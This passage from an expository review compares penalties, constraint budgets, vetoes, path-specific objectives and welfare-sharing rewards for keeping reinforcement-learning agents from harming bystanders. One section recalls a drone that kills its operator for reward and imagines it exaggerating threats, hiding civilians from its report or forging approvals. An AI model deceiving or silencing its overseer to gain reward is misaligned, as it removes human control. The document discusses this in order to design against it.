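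Both sides regard this flexibility as an advantage but disagree about what the default should be. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the act with itself and gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. They say the drug should be compared with no treatment to find out whether it harmed the patient.

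That answer works for judging a past case, but a designer building a penalty has to fix the default in advance, and that choice shapes what the agent does. For example, if the default is "usual practice" in a building where robots have always pushed people aside, pushing counts as harmless.

The list of alternative actions matters too. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. It steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, but much less severely than if it had done nothing. The manufacturer allowed the car only these two options because it assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, and the crash was 8 seconds away. Bob says that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had warned him.

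Under their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative was worse. If warning him counts as an option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. In the formula from Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero if the default is doing nothing and positive if the default is a warning. The definitions show that the dispute is over which options and default to use, but they don't settle it. A manufacturer that chose both would therefore also determine the verdict.

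An agent that plans ahead must also predict what harm it will cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore defines causal harm in terms of the agent's own internal model. If that model is wrong, the agent may expect no harm from an act that causes a great deal of it. If the designer writes the test of causation by hand, the agent can learn to exploit gaps in the test, as happened with the fault rules in racing.

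### Standing by

Suppose the bystander has collapsed before the robot arrives. Pressing an alarm takes one step and brings help in time to prevent a lasting injury. With a cause-based penalty and a do-nothing default, the robot loses 1 point by pressing the alarm and gains nothing, so it would drive past even if the penalty were 4 million.

Richens and colleagues accept this result for a passer-by who has no duty of care. They say such a person fails to benefit the patient rather than harming them, though the failure may still be morally reprehensible. For a doctor with a duty to treat, the default becomes the standard treatment, and doing nothing counts as harm. A designer can do the same for the robot by making "press the alarm" the default whenever somebody has collapsed. Any penalty above 1 is then enough. But the designer has to foresee each duty, much as an action penalty requires a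 list of forbidden acts. Dargasz's bridge simulation avoided this problem by rewarding rescues and penalising pushes separately.

Another approach, based on the mixed trolley reward, is to deduct 2 points for any injury and 3 more if the robot caused it. The next table compares this with a 5-point penalty for any injury and a 5-point penalty only for injuries the robot causes.

| Decision | Cost of avoiding the injury | Cause-based penalty of 5 | Outcome penalty of 5 | Combined penalty |
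|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to press the alarm | 1 | Drives past | Presses it | Presses it |
| Whether to lock out the cyclist | 4 | Leaves the door open | Locks it | Leaves the door open |
| Whether to push the bystander | 4 | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |

With the combined penalty, the robot helps when helping takes few steps, doesn't take control of other people when that would greatly delay its task, and doesn't injure anyone to save 4 steps. This is closer to the ordinary moral view than either penalty alone produces, but it depends on how many steps each action takes. If locking a door took one step, the robot would lock out anyone more likely than not to hurt somebody. If calling for help took three steps, it would drive past without calling.

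## Penalties, budgets and prohibitions compared

A large enough task reward can outweigh any penalty for harm. Designers can instead end the episode when harm occurs, cap the average number of harmful events, cap the number within each episode, or remove the harmful action from the agent's options.

To compare penalties, budgets and prohibitions, suppose the corridor robot's episode is now a shift of ten parcels, with a bystander in the corridor during each delivery. As before, a delivery returns 8 if the robot pushes through and 4 if it goes round, so the robot gains 4 from each injury.

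| Rule | Best policy | Average return before any penalty | Injuries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 4 per injury | Always push | 80 | 10 |
| Penalty above 4 per injury | Always go round | 40 | 0 |
| The first injury ends the shift | Always go round | 40 | 0 |
| No more than 1 injury per shift on average | Any mixture that averages 1 | 44 | 1 on average, but up to 10 in one shift |
| No more than 1 injury in any shift | Push once per shift | 44 | 1 |
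| The robot can't push | Always go round | 40 | 0 |

### Ending the episode

When an injury ends the shift, the robot loses everything it would have earned afterwards. This works like a penalty that shrinks as the shift goes on, from ten deliveries for an injury during the first delivery to one for an injury during the last. If the last bystander stands at the destination, the injury and the delivery happen in the same step, and the robot loses nothing when the shift ends.

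Ending the episode can even encourage harm when the remaining rewards are negative. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns that an agent in this position may break a safety limit on purpose to stop its losses, much as the gridworld agent stepped into the −1 square when the penalty for each step was too large. The toolbox offers a final penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If no step's penalty exceeds 1, the agent could lose at most this much by continuing forever, so it never gains by stopping early.

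*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, is less strict than ending the episode at the first violation. Each violation cuts the agent's future reward by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation, and the simulation continues. The paper argues that an agent whose episode always ends at the first violation never learns how to recover and may become too cautious. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adds that this method evaluates each step separately, so an agent can't make up for a violent impact by behaving well during the rest of the episode.

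But the cut applies to penalties as well as rewards. If a violation removes 90% of the reward, a penalty of 50 for an injury shrinks to 5. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this gives the agent a reason to commit the violation. It avoids negative rewards and rewards the desired behaviour instead, so that any cut makes the agent worse off.

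### Capping the average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and sets a limit on it. Let $R$ be the task return of an episode, $C$ the number of harmful events in it, and $d$ the violation budget. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over episodes. Most training methods can only maximise a single number, so researchers usually rewrite the problem in its Lagrangian form:

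$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and the expression falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows, so the policy cannot be the best. If a policy stays within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the expression equals the task return. The two problems therefore have the same solution.

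For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The agent then maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, which is the task return minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each harmful event. The multiplier is thus an ordinary penalty, except that the training program adjusts it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\}$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the recent average number of harmful events and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a fixed penalty as the special case where $\eta$ is 0.

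We can follow the adjustment in the ten-parcel shift, with a budget of 1 injury and $\eta = 0.3$. For simplicity, we assume the robot immediately switches to the best policy for the current penalty.

| Shift | Penalty at the start | Injuries | Penalty for the next shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 3 to 7 | Falls from 5.4 to 4.2 | 0 | 3.9 after shift 7 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
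| 9 to 17 | Falls from 6.6 to 4.2 | 0 | 3.9 after shift 17 |
| 18 | 3.9 | 10 | 6.6 |

The penalty reaches the threshold of 4 without anyone calculating it. From shift 8 onwards, the robot injures ten people in one shift out of ten, an average of exactly 1 per shift. But at any moment its policy is to push either everyone or nobody, so its behaviour after training depends on when training stops. Real agents change more gradually, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these methods can oscillate, and describes extra terms in the update that damp the swings.

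### What a cap adds to a penalty

A cap is useful when the penalty threshold varies from place to place. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that control heating and ventilation in simulated buildings. The programs had to minimize energy use and carbon emissions under a rule that every zone stay at a comfortable temperature. The occupants aren't third parties, since their comfort is part of the job, but the comparison changes only how the program enforces the rule.

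One building-control program predicted the result of each possible setting and picked the best. In 30 training scenarios, it did as well with a penalty weight of 10,000 on discomfort as with a strict limit, but in 48 new buildings it did 3.9% worse with the penalty. With a weight of 3,000, it did 7.5% worse than with the limit in the training scenarios and 379% worse in the new buildings, where it let almost every building become uncomfortable. Keeping people comfortable cost more in some buildings than in others, so a penalty large enough for one building could be too small for another. Dargasz's robot had the same problem when the map changed.

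Ramirez and colleagues add that a cap lets designers specify the result they want, while a penalty only sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target. When the researchers used the same 20 numbers as adjustment rates for a multiplier, 15 came that close. They also argue that caps make designers more accountable, because raising a cap from one injury to two is a visible change of policy, while lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

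They accept that a penalty suits a preference with no clear limit. Chen and colleagues also found this when they rescored their results as if comfort mattered much less. A penalty then beat the strict limit by up to 28%, because keeping to the limit sacrificed more for comfort than comfort was now worth.

### Why averages hide bad episodes

In the ten-parcel shift, pushing one person in every shift and pushing ten people in one shift out of ten both average 1 injury and a return of 44 per shift. A rule based only on these two averages cannot rank one policy above the other. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a similar example with a budget of 25. A policy that commits no violations in 90 episodes and 100 violations in each of another 10 has an average of 10 per episode, which is well within the budget.

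Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters in Craftax, the survival game in which cows are easy food. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive, and the game rewards achievements and health. The researchers wrote three rules, each against something they expected the agent to gain from:

- **No Killing.** The agent must not kill harmless creatures, which are cows, bats and snails. It can grow plants for food instead.
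- **Sustainability.** It must not take more than 8 units of wood in an episode.
- **Proportional Force.** It must not kill a hostile creature that is more than 5 squares away.

Each violation carried a penalty of 10. The researchers trained agents on this penalty in four ways. The simplest was to add it to the game reward, and in some versions the game also ended at the first or fourth violation. Another was to multiply the penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10. A third used a multiplier to cap the average number of violations. The last scored each episode as a whole:

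$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

Here $R$ is the game return, $v$ the number of violations and $k$ the number allowed. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when its input is well above 0 and close to 0 when it is well below. With $k = 1$, an episode with a game return of 34 scores 34 with no kills, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. The agent learns from the average of these scores, so a clean episode doesn't restore the return that a bad one lost.

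Including control experiments, the study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same world and counted violations without penalising them or ending the game.

The unpenalised agent had an average return of 37 and killed harmless creatures in 95% of episodes. The strictest versions of three of the methods brought killing close to zero, and each lowered the return by about 16%. The average cap did not, because even the tightest one the researchers tested allowed 0.5 kills per episode. A plain penalty of 10 was enough to reduce the share of episodes with kills to about 1%. This fits the threshold rule, since a kill was worth only about 2.5 points of game return.

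The methods differed when they allowed some killing. The table compares three agents with similar returns under the No Killing rule, each tested in about 2,400 episodes.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 kill in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Cap of 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
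| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode limit could also see its running total of violations. When Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents with a fixed weight, those agents' worst episodes hardly changed, so the first agent's better result came from its objective.

The fixed-weight agent's higher kill rate explains part of the gap between it and the other two. It killed almost twice as often per step, so it would have had more bad episodes even if it had spread its kills across episodes in the same way. The per-episode limit and the average cap are easier to compare because their kill rates were nearly equal, but the difference between them is only about 10 bad episodes against 31. The difference was larger under the Sustainability rule, where, at similar returns, the agent with the per-episode limit had more than one violation in 10%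 of episodes and the agent with the average cap in 55%, although one training run under that rule collapsed.

Equal kill rates also mean that the per-episode limit didn't reduce the total number of deaths. It only spread them more evenly across episodes. Singh and colleagues rightly argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another, but that also applies to the single kill that the limit allows, and the agent still killed in about half of its episodes. The more even spread matters when harms in the same episode make each other worse, such as repeated injuries to one person or the loss of a whole herd.

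The Proportional Force rule had no effect, because the unpenalised agent broke it in only about 14 steps per million. The fact that trained agents followed it is therefore no evidence that the training worked. The other results come from one game with simulated creatures and three seeds per setting.

A per-episode limit may also be impossible to meet while doing the job. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with an average budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times that budget. Most of the agents also exceeded the budget on average, but even one that averaged 19 across all episodes averaged 139 in its worst tenth. Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods, including one that showed the agent how much of its budget was left and penalised it once the budget ran out. Where hazards were dense, the agents stopped doing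 the task before their worst episodes came within budget. Several methods did succeed in simulated running tasks with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded.

### When the reward outbids the penalty

A veto doesn't depend on the size of any reward. Balogh compared vetoes with penalties in the water-giving world, where the child earns thanks worth 3 for serving a thirsty person. Suppose the child can instead do its own task for a reward of $r$, but incurs a penalty of $c$ if it lets the request lapse. It neglects the person whenever $r - c > 3$, so a penalty of 10 fails when the task's reward exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails when it exceeds 1,003.

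A fixed penalty can still be enough if the rewards are bounded. Suppose the child values every action between $-M$ and $M$. In the worst case, the only permitted action is worth $-M$ and a forbidden one is worth $M$, so the penalty $c$ must be greater than $2M$ to protect people in every case. At exactly $2M$, the two actions tie. If the corridor robot's returns always lay between −10 and 10, a penalty above 20 would be safe whatever the layout. But the designer has to know $M$ in advance, and a more valuable parcel raises it.

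Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small number doesn't stop an agent from choosing it if the reward is large enough. Balogh calculated that when the child's task gives a reward of 1 per step, halving the value of harmful actions fails for a one-off reward above 36, and dividing it by a million fails above about 34 million.

Under a veto, the agent first discards the forbidden actions and then picks the most rewarding of the rest. This works like an infinite penalty, but Balogh shows that finite scores are enough. For example, a designer could convert the values of permitted actions to scores between 1 and 2, and those of forbidden actions to scores between 0 and 1, keeping the order within each group. Every permitted action then scores higher than every forbidden one.

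In Balogh's main test, the child kept learning while the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. A veto held harm at the lowest level possible in that world in all five runs. In a separate test, the child had learned to judge poisoning correctly but still poisoned people in three of five runs without a veto. Balogh attributes this to habits from earlier training, which can persist after the judgement has been corrected.

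### The poisoned-water case

A veto can still allow harm if it considers only an action's immediate effects. Suppose someone has asked for water, the child has two steps left to serve them, and the water is poisoned. Balogh grades each action on a scale from 0 to 1, where a poisoning gets 0, a lapse gets 0.2, and no harm gets 1. It forbids any action graded below 0.5 if a better one exists.

| Action | Grade for immediate effects | Grade when later steps count |
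|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

The child harms nobody while doing its own task, so a veto on immediate harm permits it. One step later, the water is still poisoned and the child no longer has time to both replace it and serve the person, so it must either poison them or leave them thirsty. The veto didn't rule out any action until every action was harmful. A car can get into the same position by driving too fast to stop in time.

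The remedy is to grade an action by the harm it makes unavoidable:

$$g(s,a) = \min\Big\{\ell(s,a),\; \min_{s'} \max_{b}\, g(s',b)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(s,a)$ grades the immediate effects of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The second part takes the worst state $s'$ that could follow and the best action $b$ available there. If the child does its own task now, that action gets 0.2, because the best it can do afterwards is let the request lapse.

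Balogh compared the two vetoes in 162 starting situations, some in the water world and some in a second world where the child could say something harmful. The agent's reward for its own task was 60.

| Rule | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average return from the child's own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Veto on immediate harm | 18 | 35.52 |
| Veto that looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |

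In all 18 failures, the child worked while the water was poisoned and two steps remained. The veto that looked ahead prevented these failures, but the child lost two thirds of the return it could have had without a veto. In Craftax, near-full compliance reduced return by only 16%, so the return lost to a prohibition depends heavily on the environment and on how much reward the task gives.

### The costs of prohibition

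A prohibition requires someone to define what the agent may not do. If the corridor robot's designer bans only pushing, the robot uses its horn, just as it did under a penalty on pushing. A ban on any action that leads to injury covers the horn too, but the robot then needs a model that predicts injuries. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields, programs that block unsafe actions, have usually required the designer to know how the relevant parts of the world behave. The paper's method learns a model with explicit margins of error and guarantees safety with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes other attempts to build shields without knowing the model in advance.

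The designer must also decide how much risk to forbid. If the detour has a 1% chance of injuring someone, a ban on any risk keeps the robot on its dock. With a limit of 2% per trip, the robot can take the detour every day, and after 100 trips it will probably have injured someone. To choose the limit, the designer has to weigh deliveries against injuries, as they would when setting the size of a penalty.

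A prohibition has a clear advantage during training, because the agent doesn't have to cause harm to learn from it. Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the heating task. One version replaced any setting that a model predicted would make people uncomfortable with the nearest acceptable one. Early in training, agents with a fixed or adjusted penalty caused about 150 times as much discomfort as this restricted agent. With longer training, however, the agent with the adjusted penalty achieved the best overall score, while the restricted agent began to waste energy. The researchers haven't established why, but they suggest that training may have credited the agent's original choices with results that the replacements produced.

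When every option is harmful, Balogh's veto permits only the least harmful actions. If the water is poisoned and one step is left, the child lets the person go thirsty rather than poison them. A veto that blocked all harm would leave the child with no permitted action, and doing nothing is itself a lapse. Choosing the least harmful action requires a ranking of harms, which a plain list of forbidden actions doesn't contain. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) discusses two related difficulties. An agent may have caused the conflict between its rules by its own earlier actions, and a designer may want to penalise it for that whatever it does next. Some duties also arise only after a violation. For example, a robot that has knocked someone over should call for help, but a ban on knocking people over doesn't require this.

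In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object more broadly that rules and shields require principles fixed in advance and handle ambiguity and new situations poorly. They prefer agents with stable good dispositions, but their proposed system still begins with a hard filter for non-negotiable safety rules and leaves other moral choices to learned policies.

Finally, a guarantee covers only the world that the designer modelled. Balogh's child could apply its judgements to any number of new people as long as only one of them asked for water at a time, but those judgements permitted unsafe actions when two people could ask together. With clean water and two steps left, the child can safely spend one step on its own task if one person is waiting. If two are waiting, it needs both steps to serve them, so spending one on its own task leaves one of them thirsty. Balogh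 notes that a certified veto preserves judgements whether they are right or wrong. Here the veto worked as designed, but it enforced judgements that were wrong for the new situation.

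## Rewards that include other people's welfare

Penalties, budgets and vetoes restrain the agent without changing the task reward. A designer can also change what earns reward. The drone in Hamilton's story gained by killing its operator because it scored for every missile site it destroyed. Suppose it instead earns 10 points for each site it destroys with the operator's authorisation. Killing the operator or destroying the communication tower then earns nothing extra, because neither authorises the second strike that the operator forbade. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size or list the ways of silencing an operator.

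But the drone now gains whenever the operator approves a strike. If it can win approval for the second strike by exaggerating the threat or leaving nearby civilians out of its report, it earns 20. If the approval is a radio message that the drone can forge, it earns 20 without persuading anyone, and it may again have a reason to silence an operator who would object.

### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for removing this kind of incentive. The designer first chooses a part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to its reward. Farquhar et al. call this part "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. The operator's judgement is delicate because nobody can write down every opinion that the drone should or shouldn't encourage.

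An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The method cuts those chains when it scores an action. The score is

$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $U$ is the return, $a$ is the action and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have developed under a default action $\bar a$. If the default is an honest report, the drone's score for a misleading report uses the approvals that an honest one would have brought. The second strike stays forbidden in that calculation, so misleading the operator earns nothing.

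Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and an ordinary agent will barge them into a river to get past. With a path-specific objective, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so the short way is worth nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices that the path is clear and takes it, with no reason to pull them out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked here, but their method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the penalty.

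The method removes only the motive to use the delicate state. It doesn't help when harm is a by-product, as with the car that splashed pedestrians, because soaking them didn't make the trip faster. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommendation system, whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. A path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The designer also has to predict what would have happened under the default, which experiments alone can't reveal over several steps. Deciding what counts as delicate is also up to the designer, and Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision.

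### Adding a share of someone else's welfare

Another approach is to add other people's gains and losses to the reward, multiplied by a weight $w$, so that by-products also affect the agent's choices. If an injury lowers the welfare of the bystander in the corridor by 20, the robot's reward is $8 - 20w$ for pushing through and 4 for going round. The robot goes round once $w$ exceeds 0.2.

For this one choice, the weight has the same effect as an injury penalty of $20w$. In other choices the two differ, because the same weight also applies to small harms, to benefits and to everyone the robot affects. The next table uses a weight of 0.25 and assumes that startling the bystander or locking out a passer-by lowers that person's welfare by 2.

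| Possible act | Cost to the robot | Gain to others | Weighted gain | Does the robot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round to avoid injuring the bystander | 4 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Go round to avoid startling the bystander | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Press the alarm for someone who has collapsed | 1 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Lock out a passer-by with a 5% chance of injuring someone | 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.25 | No |

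In the last row, locking the door prevents an expected loss of 1 but causes the passer-by a loss of 2, so no weight is large enough to make it worthwhile. A large enough injury penalty would still make the robot lock the door, because the penalty doesn't count the loss that locking causes.

### Other people's future return

These sums assume that the robot knows how much each event matters to each person. *Be Considerate* describes agents that use an estimate instead. One agent does its task, and then others use the same place, each following a fixed policy. When the first agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

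$$\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the return somebody could expect starting from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ correctly describes their future return. The caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ is the weight on other people's return.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen where every action reduces the reward by 1. They compared it with a simplified version of the future-task method from Krakovna and colleagues, which is based on whether the agent itself could do the next cook's task. Each cell shows the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

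| Task | No extra reward | Agent's own future ability | Next cook's future return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cooking impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanuts | 0, cooking impossible | 1, cooking impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cooking impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Closing the fridge after making salad helps any later cook. But in the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, while the agent needs only a clean one. In the salt task, the agent is tall and puts the shaker on a high shelf if its reward accounts only for its own return to the kitchen. In the cookie task, the agent preheats an oven it doesn't need, which no penalty for harm would encourage.

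A larger coefficient on others' welfare doesn't always lead to a better outcome. In a second gridworld, two agents took turns building a box using a single key. With a coefficient of 0, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second could build nothing. A small coefficient made the first agent return the key, losing little or no reward. With larger coefficients, it also carried materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two fell. Once the coefficient exceeds 1, an agent will give up more than one unit of its own reward to gain one unit for someone else.

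A large coefficient can also make the agent interfere with others again. In another test, a gardener lost 20 points of reward whenever someone walked across her flowers. With a coefficient of 1, the agent walked around them. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too. Keeping that agent off the flowers was worth only 20 points at a coefficient of 1, but 200 at a coefficient of 10, more than the agent lost by building the fence.

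The extra reward arrives only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a bad result for others might avoid finishing. *Be Considerate* proves that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy is sure to finish. The 2021 version of the paper also covers people who are present at the same time as the agent, with a formula that gives the agent a share of their expected reward at every step.

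### Agents that imagine themselves in another's place

An agent with no information about other people's rewards can start from its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that learns how much return to expect from each situation it may be in. It then imagines swapping places with whoever is nearby and values the result by its own standards. It chooses actions by a weighted average:

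$$\beta \times \text{value of its own position} + (1-\beta) \times \text{value of the other's position}$$

The number $\beta$ is the agent's selfishness, and at 1 the agent ignores everyone else.

In one gridworld, a robot earned 1 for each step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps, while a cat wandered at random. A collision harmed either the robot or the cat, depending on their positions, and a harmed cat left the room. The cat was the only danger to the robot, so selfish robots tended to harm it, which made survival easier. Less selfish robots harmed it less often. They learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat. They had learned from their own collisions, without being told that cats can be hurt. A hand-written penalty of 100 for harming the cat also reduced harm, so the advantage of making the robot less selfish is that the designer doesn't have to specify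 the harm.

In the other gridworld, a robot shared nine batteries with a human who moved at random. The first battery each of them took was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 to the two of them together. A selfishness of 0.5 produced the most equal division, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

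These results depend on similar things being good or bad for the robot and its neighbour. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but connecting a cat to one would harm it. The robot can also miss harms that it doesn't suffer itself, and in the corridor this mistake is more dangerous. If it has a steel body and loses no reward when shoved, it will estimate the bystander's loss from a shove as 0, and giving that loss more weight won't protect the bystander. The experiments also gave the robot a ready-made way to compute what it would observe in the other agent's place, even when that agent was outside its field of view.

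One reply is to have the learner project only its dislikes onto the other agent, since physical damage is bad for most bodies while tastes vary. That doesn't help the steel robot. Another is to learn how the other agent differs. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) trained a network to convert a description of the other agent's situation into one in which the learner would act as the other agent did. If the learner collects green pellets and its neighbour collects red ones, the network learns to swap the colours. The learner can then value the converted situation by its own standards, which also keeps both agents' rewards on a similar scale. The method requires the two agents' preferences to correspond in this way.

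*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tests projection with agents that learn a model of their own reward and use it to estimate other agents' rewards from their observed behavior. In three games where the same events earned everyone the same reward, the agents learned to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In two of those games, they did as well as agents that could see one another's rewards. When the same events earn agents different rewards, the model estimates what the observer would have earned in the other agent's place, not what the other agent earned.

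Misjudging how much something harms others matters as much as misjudging what harms them. Suppose the corridor robot gives the bystander's welfare a weight of 0.3 and thinks an injury is equally likely to lower that welfare by 20 or by 2. The average is 11, which the robot counts as a loss of 3.3, so it pushes past to gain 4. If the true figure is 20, it should have gone round. *Be Considerate* includes a cautious alternative that uses the worst possibility with any chance of being true. The robot then counts a loss of 6 and goes round, but it will also make long detours to avoid harms that almost certainly aren't real.

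### How much self-interest cooperation allows

The corridor's weight of 0.2 came from one robot and one bystander. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured the weight needed when several learning agents affect one another. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ receives

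$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The self-interest level is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while still finding cooperation worthwhile. Willis and colleagues first trained agents that kept all of their reward, then lowered the share $s$ in steps until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they measured. The last column gives their result as the weight each agent puts on another's reward, relative to a weight of 1 on its own.

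| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because sharing didn't help | Not applicable |

In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left, and a patch with none left never recovers. Agents that kept 33% of their reward and shared the rest collected an average of 295 apples between them, while agents that kept 29% collected 540. Overharvesting hurts six others at once, so agents can learn to avoid it even if they value each of the others less than themselves. If taking the last apple earns an agent 1 and reduces each of the others' rewards by 0.5, a weight just above a third on each of those rewards is enough to stop it. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. After training with shared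 rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came entirely from its share of the others' harvest.

In Externality Mushrooms, total reward was highest when one agent out of five behaved selfishly, even though the game looked like a similar conflict between private and common interests. A designer can therefore misjudge whether a task needs any sharing. The amount of sharing needed also depends on how training starts. Agents that had first learned the game alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward, though they took longer. The exchange protects only its members, so a bystander with no share in it would get no protection at any value of $s$.

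### Whose welfare, on what scale

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studied small gridworlds in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, compared with when the assistant acted at random. Depending on its objective and abilities, the assistant reduced that influence in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest rate came from an assistant that pursued the user's apparent goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it did when the bystander moved near the user.

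Giving the user's and bystander's influence equal weight helped the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new assistant increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and the paper says there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

Deciding to treat everyone equally still doesn't determine the scale for measuring each person's reward, a problem that also arose with the two trolley rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that nobody can infer this scale from people's choices, because doubling a person's reward function wouldn't change what they choose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also has to put several stakeholders' preferences on a common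 scale before averaging them.

Rescaling everyone's preferences to run from 0 to 1 puts them on a common scale but loses information about how strongly each person is affected. Suppose the corridor has no detour, two people are waiting for parcels, and the robot can only push or stay on the dock. Pushing is worth 1 to each recipient and 0 to the bystander, and staying is the reverse. Pushing therefore totals 2 and staying totals 1, because a late parcel now counts as much as an injury.

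Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods from voting theory, which use only people's rankings of policies. One of these methods lets each group veto a share of the possible policies equal to the group's share of the people. In the corridor, a policy is a probability of pushing. The bystander can veto the third of policies that push most often, and the two recipients can veto the two thirds that push least often. The only policy left is to push on two trips out of three. This method treats the three people fairly as voters, but their rankings don't show how much worse an injury is than a delay.

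### One injury against many small gains

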